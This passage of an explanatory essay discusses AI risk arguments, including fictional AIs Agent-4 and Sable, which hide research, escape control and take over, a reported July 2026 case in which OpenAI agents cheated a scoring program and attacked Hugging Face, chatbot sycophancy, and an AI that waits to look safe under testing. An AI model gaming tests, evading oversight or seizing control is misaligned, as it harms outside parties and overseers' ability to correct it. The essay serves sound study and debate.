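Many people would find even that hard to believe of the chatbots they use. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), published a month after *AI 2027*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein agree that the classic arguments look weaker than they once did. They distinguish a modest reading of the orthogonality thesis, that a capable AI isn't necessarily a good one, from a stronger reading, that an AI's goals are a random draw from all possible goals. Most possible goals leave no room for people, so on the stronger reading disaster is likely.

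Language models don't fit the stronger reading, because they learn by imitating human text, so their goals seem vaguely human. They also became excellent at reasoning without becoming maximizers of any kind. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 fetching its user some paperclips and then consuming the world to recount them. They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome was a great exaggeration.

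Salib had also argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't ensure that the successor shared its goals. *AI 2027* accepts the worry. Agent-4 deliberately holds back research that would lead to its replacement by an AI with other goals, and it designs Agent-5 only once it thinks it can control the result. By then it has 300,000 researchers working at 60 times human speed, so each does a year's work in about six days. The rest of the race ending depends on this being enough for Agent-4 to control its successor, and no one knows whether it would be.

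Salib and Goldstein don't conclude that AI is safe. They point out that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which rewards correct answers to difficult problems instead of just imitating people. AlphaZero was trained in a similar way. It taught itself board games and plays them in ways that people find strange. Any human-like goals that a model picked up from text could drift during this phase. *AI 2027* tells nearly the same story, in which a model first develops a decent character and heavy training on tasks then spoils it, so the essay and the scenario disagree less about language models than the essay's title suggests.

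They also worry that human-like goals don't guarantee safety, since humans are dangerous to one another. People with understandable aims compete for scarce resources, which leads to everything from petty crime to world wars. AIs and humans would compete in the same way, and each side's behavior would depend on what it expected of the other. They therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. The proposal has the same weakness as Clippy's appeal to "symmetry", since a contract protects the weaker party only while the stronger one has a reason to keep it.

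### Would a fanatic survive its own training?

An older argument against paperclip maximizers, which doesn't depend on language models, is that developers would weed out "fanatical" AIs, meaning those that would do anything to maximize one number.

If a thousand factories installed an AI that gambles on a takeover with a 0.1% chance of success, about 999 attempts would fail. The owners would switch those machines off, and the developers would build the next version differently. A small theft or a convenient accident might go unnoticed and even improve the AI's score. But open violence would get the AI deleted unless it succeeded completely, so an AI that learns by trial and error can't work its way up to conquering the world.

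An AI fixated on a single goal also copes badly with changes of plan. Suppose a factory switches from red paint to blue and wants to update its AI. An AI that cares only about red paint has to resist the update, and will probably be caught. An AI without such a fixation accepts the update and later receives more computing power. On this view, training is like dog breeding, which made dogs docile because people kept the ones that didn't bite. *AI 2027* reverses the comparison, with people ending up like corgis.

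The argument works well against the impatient maximizer, which also makes the most exciting story. It has less force against a patient one, because developers can remove only the AIs they catch, and an AI that waits until it is likely to win looks the same in every test as one that would never try. An AI that has learned not to hurt people may have learned this only under the conditions of its training, as the small network learned to look for cheese in one corner. The argument also assumes that AIs will improve slowly and that taking over the world is hard, so that there will be plenty of failed attempts to learn from. Finally, it assumes that the owners disapprove of harmful behavior, but a dictator who trains an AI for war, or a company that ignores the harm while profits rise, is selecting for AIs that hurt people.

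Ruling out every AI fanatically devoted to a single goal might not rule out Agent-4, an AI in *AI 2027*. Its copies let people switch them off, it does useful work, and it has no single number to maximize. It therefore passes most of the tests that a fanatic would fail according to the argument against the paperclip maximizer, yet humanity still dies in the scenario's race ending. This doesn't make that ending likely, but refuting the paperclip maximizer does little to refute *AI 2027*.

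### The Hugging Face break-in

In a real case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their motive was as mundane as any of Agent-4's. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why the agents did it. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

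According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. As the investigators reconstructed it, the motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

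In this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face for much the same reason that students want to know how an examiner awards marks, not out of a grudge or a wish for freedom. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". The case supports the part of the paperclip argument that newcomers find hardest to accept, that an AI can do serious harm in pursuit of something petty. It also weakens the reassuring comparison with chess programs, whose goals end with the game. The agents' interest in the scoring program may well have ended with the test, but during the test it led them to attack an outside company.

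The case is much weaker evidence of what the agents wanted for its own sake. Finding out how a test works is normally an instrumental goal, and several terminal goals would explain it. An agent would study the scoring program if it wanted reward, liked finishing tasks, or thought it was following an instruction to pass. These motives belong in different rows of Kokotajlo's table and could lead to different behavior elsewhere. He suggests that one way to tell them apart is to offer an AI a large reward for plainly violating its instructions. An AI that wants reward above all should accept the offer.

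The agents didn't all behave alike, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, LessWrong's page on the report, includes an excerpt in which one agent calls another's activity malicious and decides not to take part. A commenter asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honor virtuous agents. Neither its refusal nor the other agents' cheating reveals a terminal goal.

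Even the finding about motive is somewhat uncertain, because it rests largely on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Somebody would have to look at the training to learn where the behavior came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to pursue questions such as whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehavior. *AI 2027* can answer that question for Agent-4 because the training is fictional. METR thinks a full investigation of a real AI could take weeks or months.

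## The goals of Sable in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A few months after *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they call for an international treaty against building one. The middle of the book is a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares explain much of how Sable thinks and how it wins, but they don't name what it ultimately wants.

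### What readers learn about Sable

Galvanic, the fictional company that makes Sable, sets it to work on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The book is precise about how much thinking follows. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, quotes the figures. Sable thinks mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Each of 200,000 chips produces a hundred lists a second for 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds:

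100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1,152,000,000,000 lists.

If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all.

The book gives much less space to Sable's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the main passage about them in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page of the book's online supplement. In it, training has given Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to "always probe the boundaries of every problem" and to "never waste a scarce resource". Sable isn't seeking knowledge only to find new ways to attack the mathematics, and it isn't enjoying itself, since it doesn't work much like a human inside.

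Knowledge and thrift presumably began as instrumental goals because they helped Sable solve problems in training, and Sable now pursues them partly for their own sake. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* acquired its drives in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares call Sable's tendencies the seeds of "weird" preferences that nobody intended, but they don't describe what those preferences eventually are.

Sable gathers resources throughout the three-chapter story, but even the ending doesn't reveal its ultimate goal. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the plot: Sable escapes its makers' control, starts a pandemic and becomes a true superintelligence, then covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and launches probes to conquer more of the universe. An AI that wanted paperclips or digits of pi would have built the same things. In *Instrumental Convergence*,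 another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

### Why the authors kept it vague

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their approach in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they point out that the more a story says about the future, the more it can get wrong. Suppose that a story contains ten details and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the details are independent, the chance that the whole story is right is

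0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. An eleventh detail such as "and it wanted paperclips", with perhaps one chance in a million, would make the story almost certainly false.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they can forecast the destination without being able to forecast the route, because almost all routes end in the same place. Ten or a hundred stories would show this better than one, but they didn't have room for more. They also think the true future would make a bad story. Someone who tried to tell people in 1925 about social media and obesity would have to explain so much unfamiliar technology that nobody would believe the account. They therefore describe their story as more plausible than the real future will be, "and thus less realistic".

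Yudkowsky and Soares say all of this about the plot and don't apply it to Sable's goal in particular. It fits the goal well, though, since they think the goal is the hardest thing to predict. But a single story can't show that nearly all routes lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and write that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". Readers therefore have to believe in strange goals before they meet Sable, and Yudkowsky and Soares prepare them with a parable, a comparison with evolution and a chatbot called Mink.

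### The right number of stones in a nest

The parable is about intelligent birds who evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. They resemble the aliens in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, but here one of them understands the situation. The supplement continues their conversation in *Orthogonality*, where a boy-bird worries that their feelings about nests might be arbitrary. A girl-bird tells him that thirteen stones really are correct and nine are not. An alien who doesn't care isn't disagreeing with them, just as an alien without a sense of humor doesn't prove that no jokes are funny. The alien could learn to work out which jokes birds find funny, but it wouldn't enjoy them.

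The boy-bird has a better argument than the Pebblesorters did. He points out that by the time aliens can edit their own minds, they will probably be traveling among the stars and could build correct nests with a tiny share of their resources, so they would only have to care a little. People make the same argument about superintelligence, which could presumably spare one planet for humans.

Suppose that a civilization owns a hundred billion stars and gives each of its interests a share in proportion to how much it cares. An interest with a billionth of the total weight would still get

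100,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 100 stars.

The girl-bird answers that the aliens would give correct nests no weight at all, rather than a little, so correct nests would get zero stars. If the aliens wanted to add new goals to themselves, they would choose ones that better suited their existing purposes.

This argument is convincing for nests, because other species had no reason to evolve an interest in them, but less so for an AI that has read an enormous amount of human writing and been trained by people who want it to be helpful. Such an AI might well end up with a small but real concern for humans. When the boy-bird asks about a machine that the aliens might build by accident, the girl-bird is even less hopeful, because building a mind is so unlike evolving one. But that difference could also make the machine more like its makers, depending on how they build it.

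Yudkowsky and Soares also make the argument without birds, using a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same argument with a visitor who pays for paperclips. A mind that only wanted cubes could make them just as well as the person. It could also "ace a written exam on ethics", because it would know which action was the most moral even though it would not act on that knowledge. People can call its goal arbitrary, but it can also call human goals arbitrary.

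Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of this shows how easy such an AI would be to create, so they turn to evolution to address that question.

### Squirrels and junk food

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* starts with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter, hunger and mating could store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could understand such a plan. Natural selection therefore favored a simple urge to hide nuts. The urge is crude enough that squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of what they hide. Beavers have a similar urge to plug holes where they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

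The comparison then proceeds in four steps:

1. Human ancestors also had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which at the time usually meant nutritious food.
2. People later became clever enough to make foods that taste better than anything their ancestors ate. The tastiest of these are bad for them, and people eat them anyway.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection more than engineering. It strengthens whatever produces good behavior at the time, even if that is a shallow urge and not the goal the developers had in mind.
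4. A much more capable AI will have far more ways to satisfy its urges, so it will pursue things that its developers never wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the third step has already happened. Developers rewarded chatbots for answers that users liked, and the chatbots seem to have acquired an urge to flatter people, including people on the edge of psychosis. A chatbot that wanted its users to be well would praise them only when praise would help.

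Critics mostly attack the third step. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that natural selection could never aim human motives directly at genetic fitness. AI developers are better placed, because today's models have to understand what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early on. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand these concepts without caring about them, but thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape what the AI wants.

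This is a strong objection to the squirrel example, because the squirrel had to act before it could understand. It is weaker against another argument on the same page of the supplement. An AI may understand both what helps people and what makes them click the thumbs-up button, but if nearly every answer in its training does both, it could learn to care about either, like the AI that came to care about smiles. An AI that understands more concepts has more possible goals that fit its training, including bad ones.

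Kraus has a different objection to the comparison with evolution, which is that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, try clever test cases and make changes. Nor did evolution have to produce something that customers would pay for and regulators would allow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so passing the early tests doesn't show that it will behave later. Kraus answers that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp break between the two situations. If AIs improve gradually, developers could notice the equivalent of a sweet tooth and correct it while it was still harmless.

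### A taste test with bear fat

The book also makes the bolder claim that nobody could have predicted what humans would end up wanting. In its example, aliens know that early humans evolved to crave fat, sugar and salt. As LessWrong user Aggliu summarizes the argument, the aliens could predict that we would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but not that it would be ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well. Similarly, we could know how developers trained an AI and still be unable to predict exactly what it would do with the future.

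Aggliu made the snack and served it to people alongside ice cream. Six tasters scored both out of ten, and each food averaged 8.5. Three tasters preferred the ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a ten. Their scores appear in the comments on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point*.

A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky pointed out that supermarkets don't sell bear fat, and guessed that some of his followers were determined to prove him wrong. Six people who volunteered to eat bear fat are a small and self-selected sample, but the result suggests that the aliens would have correctly predicted what people enjoy, and that their only mistake would have been about what people buy.

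Another commenter thought that even this was predictable, because cows are easier to farm than bears, raw meat from wild animals may contain parasites, and people find a bowl of pure fat harder to digest than cream, in which the fat is already mixed with water. Somebody replied that such explanations are easy to produce once you know the answer, and asked for an equally good prediction about something the commenter didn't already know. The commenter declined, arguing that nobody has to make the prediction a million years in advance, since aliens who had reached Earth could kidnap a few humans and feed them different foods. The commenter compared this to driving in fog, where you only need to be able to stop within the distance you can see.

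Even if the aliens could have predicted ice cream, evolution didn't select for it, so the basic comparison still holds. The claim about unpredictability matters more for how the story treats Sable. If nobody can know what a trained AI will want, Yudkowsky and Soares are right to leave Sable's goal unspecified. But the story could have told readers more about that goal if careful people could make a reasonable guess by studying the training, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to do for *AI 2027*.

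### Mink's four strange wishes

Mink is a chatbot whose makers want it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten describes four versions of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario in which Mink becomes superintelligent, each further from what its makers intended. Alexander compares the last three versions with the tastes of humans and animals.

| Complications | What Mink ends up wanting | Comparison |
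|---|---|---|
| None | Humans in cages who chat all day and say how delightful it is | |
| One minor | Artificial partners who are always delighted, with no humans left alive | Men who prefer anime characters to real women |
| One modest | Artificial partners who send it nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" | Drugs that stimulate the brain's reward system more than real rewards do |
| One big | Angry partners | The peacock's tail |

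In the version without complications, Mink does what its makers asked, so this is an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this version a stupid toy example and don't think reality would be so simple. In the other versions, Mink has learned to want something that resembled good conversation only during training, which is an inner alignment failure.

The sequence works well as teaching because readers see the goal change at each step. By the third version, Mink wants something as pointless as paperclips, but readers can trace that goal back, step by step, to a sensible request. A mechanism also explains the middle two steps. Something in Mink responds to lively conversation, and an imitation can trigger that response more strongly than the real thing.

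The angry partners have no such mechanism. Alexander asks why Mink would come to prefer them and answers, "Who knows?" As he understands it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humans turned out at least this strangely. Evolution selected them for having children, and some of them join monasteries. No cautious person would have predicted that, so a cautious person's guess about AI is probably not strange enough either. This is a fair warning against confidence, but one surprising outcome can't show how often training produces surprises this large. A chatbot that wanted to make people angry would also probably do badly at keeping them chatting.

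Mink could hide the preference, but Alexander adds that it might not be lying when it claims to want pleasant chats with humans. A woman who has never heard of opioids would honestly say that she wants ordinary things and not heroin. Mink might likewise discover its favorite thing only once it can make it, so nobody could have learned the preference earlier by asking.

### What the reviewers doubted

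Alexander thinks the book does "a remarkably good job" of explaining how an AI could end up with the wrong goals, though he wonders whether that is the step most people doubt. He criticizes Sable's story as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". In *AI 2027*, which he helped write, the AI goes wrong gradually and companies hand it control because doing so makes economic sense. Sable goes from safe to dangerous very suddenly because of an invented technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander suspects the technique was added to justify the authors' expectations, and he thinks each further twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounds crazy.

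In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events because a faster one would have seemed less plausible. They add that real events don't have to seem plausible. They say readers wouldn't have believed a story in which the fictional company Galvanic released a pornographic anime companion and won a defense contract while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler, but that this happened with the company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

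This doesn't answer Alexander's question about the new technique. AI in Context, who made the video version, answer it better. They had Sable reason in words and run as many separate copies, like a larger version of today's models, and found that the story still worked. They list eight changes to the book's version, all of which concern how Sable thinks and acts rather than what it wants.

Kraus finds the people in the story harder to believe than the machine, because Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. The book does give Galvanic half a dozen precautions, which worked on its earlier models. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It explains that Galvanic is fairly careful because Sable needed a challenge, and that it isn't more careful partly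 because carelessness is realistic. That carelessness seems easier to believe after the real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI found out within days that its own agents were probably responsible, which supports Kraus's point about the plague.

None of these objections is about Sable's goal. More general reviewers were also both interested and doubtful. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, one wrote that the scenarios seemed "too bizarre to be true" but that he couldn't be sure they were wrong, while Ian Leslie in The Observer had a lot of fun but remained unconvinced. A favorable review on LessWrong, also called *Book Review*, accepts the book's title with "probably" added before "dies".

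### A goal without a name

Leaving Sable's goal unspecified solves several old problems. Yudkowsky had complained for years that people took the paperclip maximizer for a machine that somebody had ordered to make paperclips, and nobody could make that mistake about Sable. The story also gives readers no comical goal to laugh at, and critics can't object that no company would build such a machine, because Galvanic only wanted Sable to do mathematics.

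But Sable's goal also gives readers nothing to picture. In a blog post about a draft of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson sums up Yudkowsky's warning as an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". That is accurate, but a reader of Sable's story could say little more about the goal. Someone who finishes *Friendship Is Optimal* can explain what CelestAI wants and what is wrong with it.

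Leaving Sable's goals largely unspecified also loses the point Yudkowsky says he invented paperclips to make, which is that a powerful AI might create something worthless. Readers know only that Sable values knowledge, skill and not wasting anything, which many people admire. A reader who expects a superior mind to create something wonderful can easily imagine that Sable did, because the story never shows it making something as worthless as a heap of paperclips.

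In their hostile response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that one would expect a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be filled with evidence. The charge of unfalsifiability fits Sable's goal rather well. If a story predicted that AIs would come to want angry conversations, developers could look for early signs of this and perhaps find none, whereas almost anything they found would be compatible with a prediction that AIs will want "something weird".

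Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who aren't persuaded to write their own story in equal detail. They say, in their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise might expose a lazy assumption about how people would stop a hostile AI. It can't settle whether the AI would be hostile, because anyone who writes about an AI that cares for people will be told that its caring is unrealistic.

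The argument behind the story is easier to test than the story itself because it makes a claim about existing systems, that training gives them an urge to please people instead of a wish to help them. Researchers can check what a chatbot does when flattering a user would clearly do harm. If better training made the flattery disappear even in unfamiliar situations, that would count against the comparison with squirrels. It would make Yudkowsky and Soares's main example much weaker, but it wouldn't refute their claim about superintelligence, since they expect new problems to appear when an AI becomes powerful.

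Mink's four versions, each with a different goal, give readers something to picture while making it clear that none of them is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for ten stories about Sable, but they could have written several last pages for the same story, with a different strange thing covering the Earth in each. By their own account, an AI's final goal hardly affects how it takes over, so the rest of the story could have stayed as it is.

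## What tests and reactions show about readers

Reviews and forum comments come from people motivated enough to write them, so they are a poor guide to what most readers take from a story. Surveys and experiments can reach people who don't write reviews, but their results are easy to misread because a story about a machine's goal can affect readers in three separate ways. Readers may *understand* why a very clever machine could still pursue a worthless goal, they may *believe* that a real AI could turn out like that, and they may *worry* more about AI.

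Understanding the paperclip argument, believing it and worrying about AI don't always go together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximizer accurately, but calls such scenarios "highly unrealistic" because it doesn't accept that intelligence and values can be so completely separate. Somebody who has nightmares about Skynet is worried without having understood the point about paperclips. People can also believe the whole argument and stay calm. In Scott Alexander's 2016 survey of his blog's readers, a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* found four people who were as sure as the scale allowed that human-level AI was coming, that a superintelligence would turn hostile and that it would win, but who rated their own concern at 1 or 2 out of 10.

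Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, so misunderstanding by one side doesn't seem to be the main reason experts disagree. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists on opposite sides, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, so a better story about goals would not obviously bring them closer together.

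### Five essays and 3,600 readers

Alexander wanted to find out which essay on AI risk best convinced newcomers. In his call for volunteers, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he told them they could stop reading whenever they liked, since a persuasive essay has to hold people's attention. The last digit of each person's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and two-thirds of the readers had no idea who had written theirs. Of the 3,627 people who took part, 70% said they read to the end.

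Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read any of the AI essays ended up more concerned than the control group, but the differences among the four AI essays were not statistically significant. When 2,347 people answered again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

A null result like this means more in a large experiment than in a small one. A common rule of thumb says that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. If Alexander's five groups were equal, each had about 725 people, so he could reliably have detected a difference of

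√(16 ÷ 725) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations,

which is small. If one of the essays had been much more persuasive than the others, he would probably have noticed.

Alexander's volunteers were far from typical. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it fairly well. The closest he had to a group of newcomers was the 38% with "a little familiarity", whose concern rose by 0.8 points. A commenter suggested that people might have raised their answers out of politeness, since they could tell someone was trying to convince them, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Alexander had surveyed only half the sample beforehand, so that the other half would have no earlier answer to anchor them. Both halves gave similar answers, which is evidence against anchoring but doesn't rule out politeness.

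The experiment also measured belief and worry but not understanding. Participants rated how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity", and the average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8. A reader who had learned that a paperclip maximizer bears people no ill will might reasonably have lowered their rating, and would then have appeared less convinced than a reader who raised theirs after imagining an AI with a grudge.

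### "I'm not five years old"

One of the four essays, *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI* by Lyle Cantor, told the paperclip story as a parable. Cantor then wrote that readers might find it silly because they were sure the machine would become intelligent enough to see that paperclips were a stupid use of the world's resources. He asked them why they thought so.

One reader stopped reading when Cantor raised an objection she didn't share. "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that," she wrote in the comments. She had grown up on science fiction and took it for granted that an alien mind would not think like a human one. She felt that Cantor was talking down to her, though she accepted that he probably included the objection because many people raise it.

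Cantor replied that he considered the orthogonality thesis the major obstacle to persuading people about AI risk. He had assumed that the vast majority of readers would think an AI couldn't have a goal as stupid as maximizing paperclips, so he stated the argument, then raised their objection and answered it. He agreed that it was rude to tell readers what they were thinking and that the habit was probably worth breaking. But he suspected that it might still work on people who really did have that objection.

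Some readers understand the orthogonality thesis and still object to the paperclip scenario, so repeating the parable to them would not help. They include the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given end, from general intelligence, which can also reason about ends. They argue that a superintelligence would have both, so it could think about ethics well enough to avoid a paperclip catastrophe. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) is Olle Häggström's response to this argument. He says an AI would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. Whether it would reflect on its final goal is a separate question, as is whether it would then change that goal.

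Neither the exchange in the comments nor the experiment can show whether the parable helped Cantor's essay. The essay was about a fifth as long as the others and more academic, and several people disliked it for being dry. Its effect faded the most over the following month, which Alexander attributes to noise. The parable may have made the essay more persuasive while the prose made it less so. Alexander would have needed to test a second version without the paperclips to separate the two effects.

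### A story that is meant to sound insane

Journalists have also handled the silliness in different ways. CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article on the website of a Cambridge research center, opens by saying that the end may come from a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips" rather than from an evil robot overlord. It then reports Bostrom's complaint that people imagine such machines as clever math nerds. Here the odd goal works as Yudkowsky and Bostrom intended. Two years later, a special report in The Economist called the paperclip maximizer an "apparently silly scenario" and played down the danger of AI running out of control. The word "apparently" suggests that the writer saw a serious point underneath. If so, the writer understood the idea and was still fairly relaxed about it.

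A commenter on an effective altruism forum has argued that the paperclip story teaches because it is silly. The commenter compared it to a koan, a short Zen Buddhist tale that sounds absurd until the student has a certain insight. In the commenter's view, people find the paperclip story "totally insane" until they grasp orthogonality, and then it makes sense. The commenter thought a more realistic story couldn't produce that insight because it resembles familiar films about evil robots, mad scientists and genies who grant tricky wishes, so readers can follow it without changing their assumptions. The commenter therefore wanted to keep the paperclips and write more detailed stories for people to read afterward.

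This is a good account of what happens when the story works, but it leaves out everybody who finds the story insane and goes away. Zen students have a teacher and plenty of time, while someone who reads about paperclips in a magazine may give them thirty seconds. The account also doesn't fit the reader who gave up on Cantor's essay, because the goal never seemed strange to her and so could not give her any insight. A reader can also feel that everything fits after learning the wrong lesson. This happened to the LessWrong user who discovered in 2023 that Yudkowsky rejected the version in all the usual introductions.

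If the koan argument is right, people who at first find the story absurd should later be better than people who read something more believable at explaining why a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

### A compelling argument about music

Polls of the general public include people who don't follow the debate. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four small polls with about 570 Americans, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

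In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. On average, the estimates rose by about 1.3%. If reading made no difference and people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would happen about 7% of the time. The arguments may have had an effect, but this result alone is weak evidence of one.

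The arguments that most raised estimates of extinction risk were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or everything happening too fast. Arguments about hostile or competing new agents did less well, including the one closest to the paperclip maximizer, about capable agents whose goals don't match ours. Appeals to expert opinion did worst. A commenter pointed out that this argument included a 5% estimate of the chance of extinction, while the average person had started at 24%, so people may have moved toward the experts' number.

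One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to producing music. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. So when people call an argument about AI compelling, they may mean that it is well put or that they agree with some part of it, or they may not mean much by it.

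With about 45 people per argument, the rule of thumb gives

√(16 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

as the smallest difference between two arguments that the poll could reliably detect. The ranking is therefore shaky, and Grace herself calls the polls "small and scrappy". Participants also answered whether they understood the argument, but someone who thinks a paperclip maximizer hates people would presumably say yes.

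The polls are more useful as a warning about method. In the first one, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Removing the counterarguments reversed the overall direction. People also changed their estimates more when they answered with a slider, perhaps because they couldn't find their earlier answer. Asking people whether they have changed their minds may be even less reliable, because a reader who has just finished a warning knows which answer is expected. In a pilot test by Noah C. Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes with some educational material.

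Experts don't necessarily know these ideas better than other readers do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% said they knew it at least fairly well. But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them must have believed something like the conclusion without knowing the usual argument for it, and they could have got it from fiction, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as easily as from Bostrom.

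Field also gave each expert one of four texts to read, ranging from a vivid story of the near future to an ordinary WIRED article about AI that left extinction out. He found no significant differences in how the texts changed the experts' views. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the study was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more. The written answers are more informative. One expert thought the top misconception about AI risk was that AIs would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another dismissed the assigned text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

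### Jobs, Harvard and Hugging Face

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

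This method ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly, but for the same reason it can't measure how worried anyone is. A person who is terrified of extinction but even more afraid for their children will keep picking the message about children, and so will a person who finds extinction ridiculous. Each message was also only a sentence or so long, too short to explain how a machine gets its goals. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction rank low because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect a takeover with anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this.

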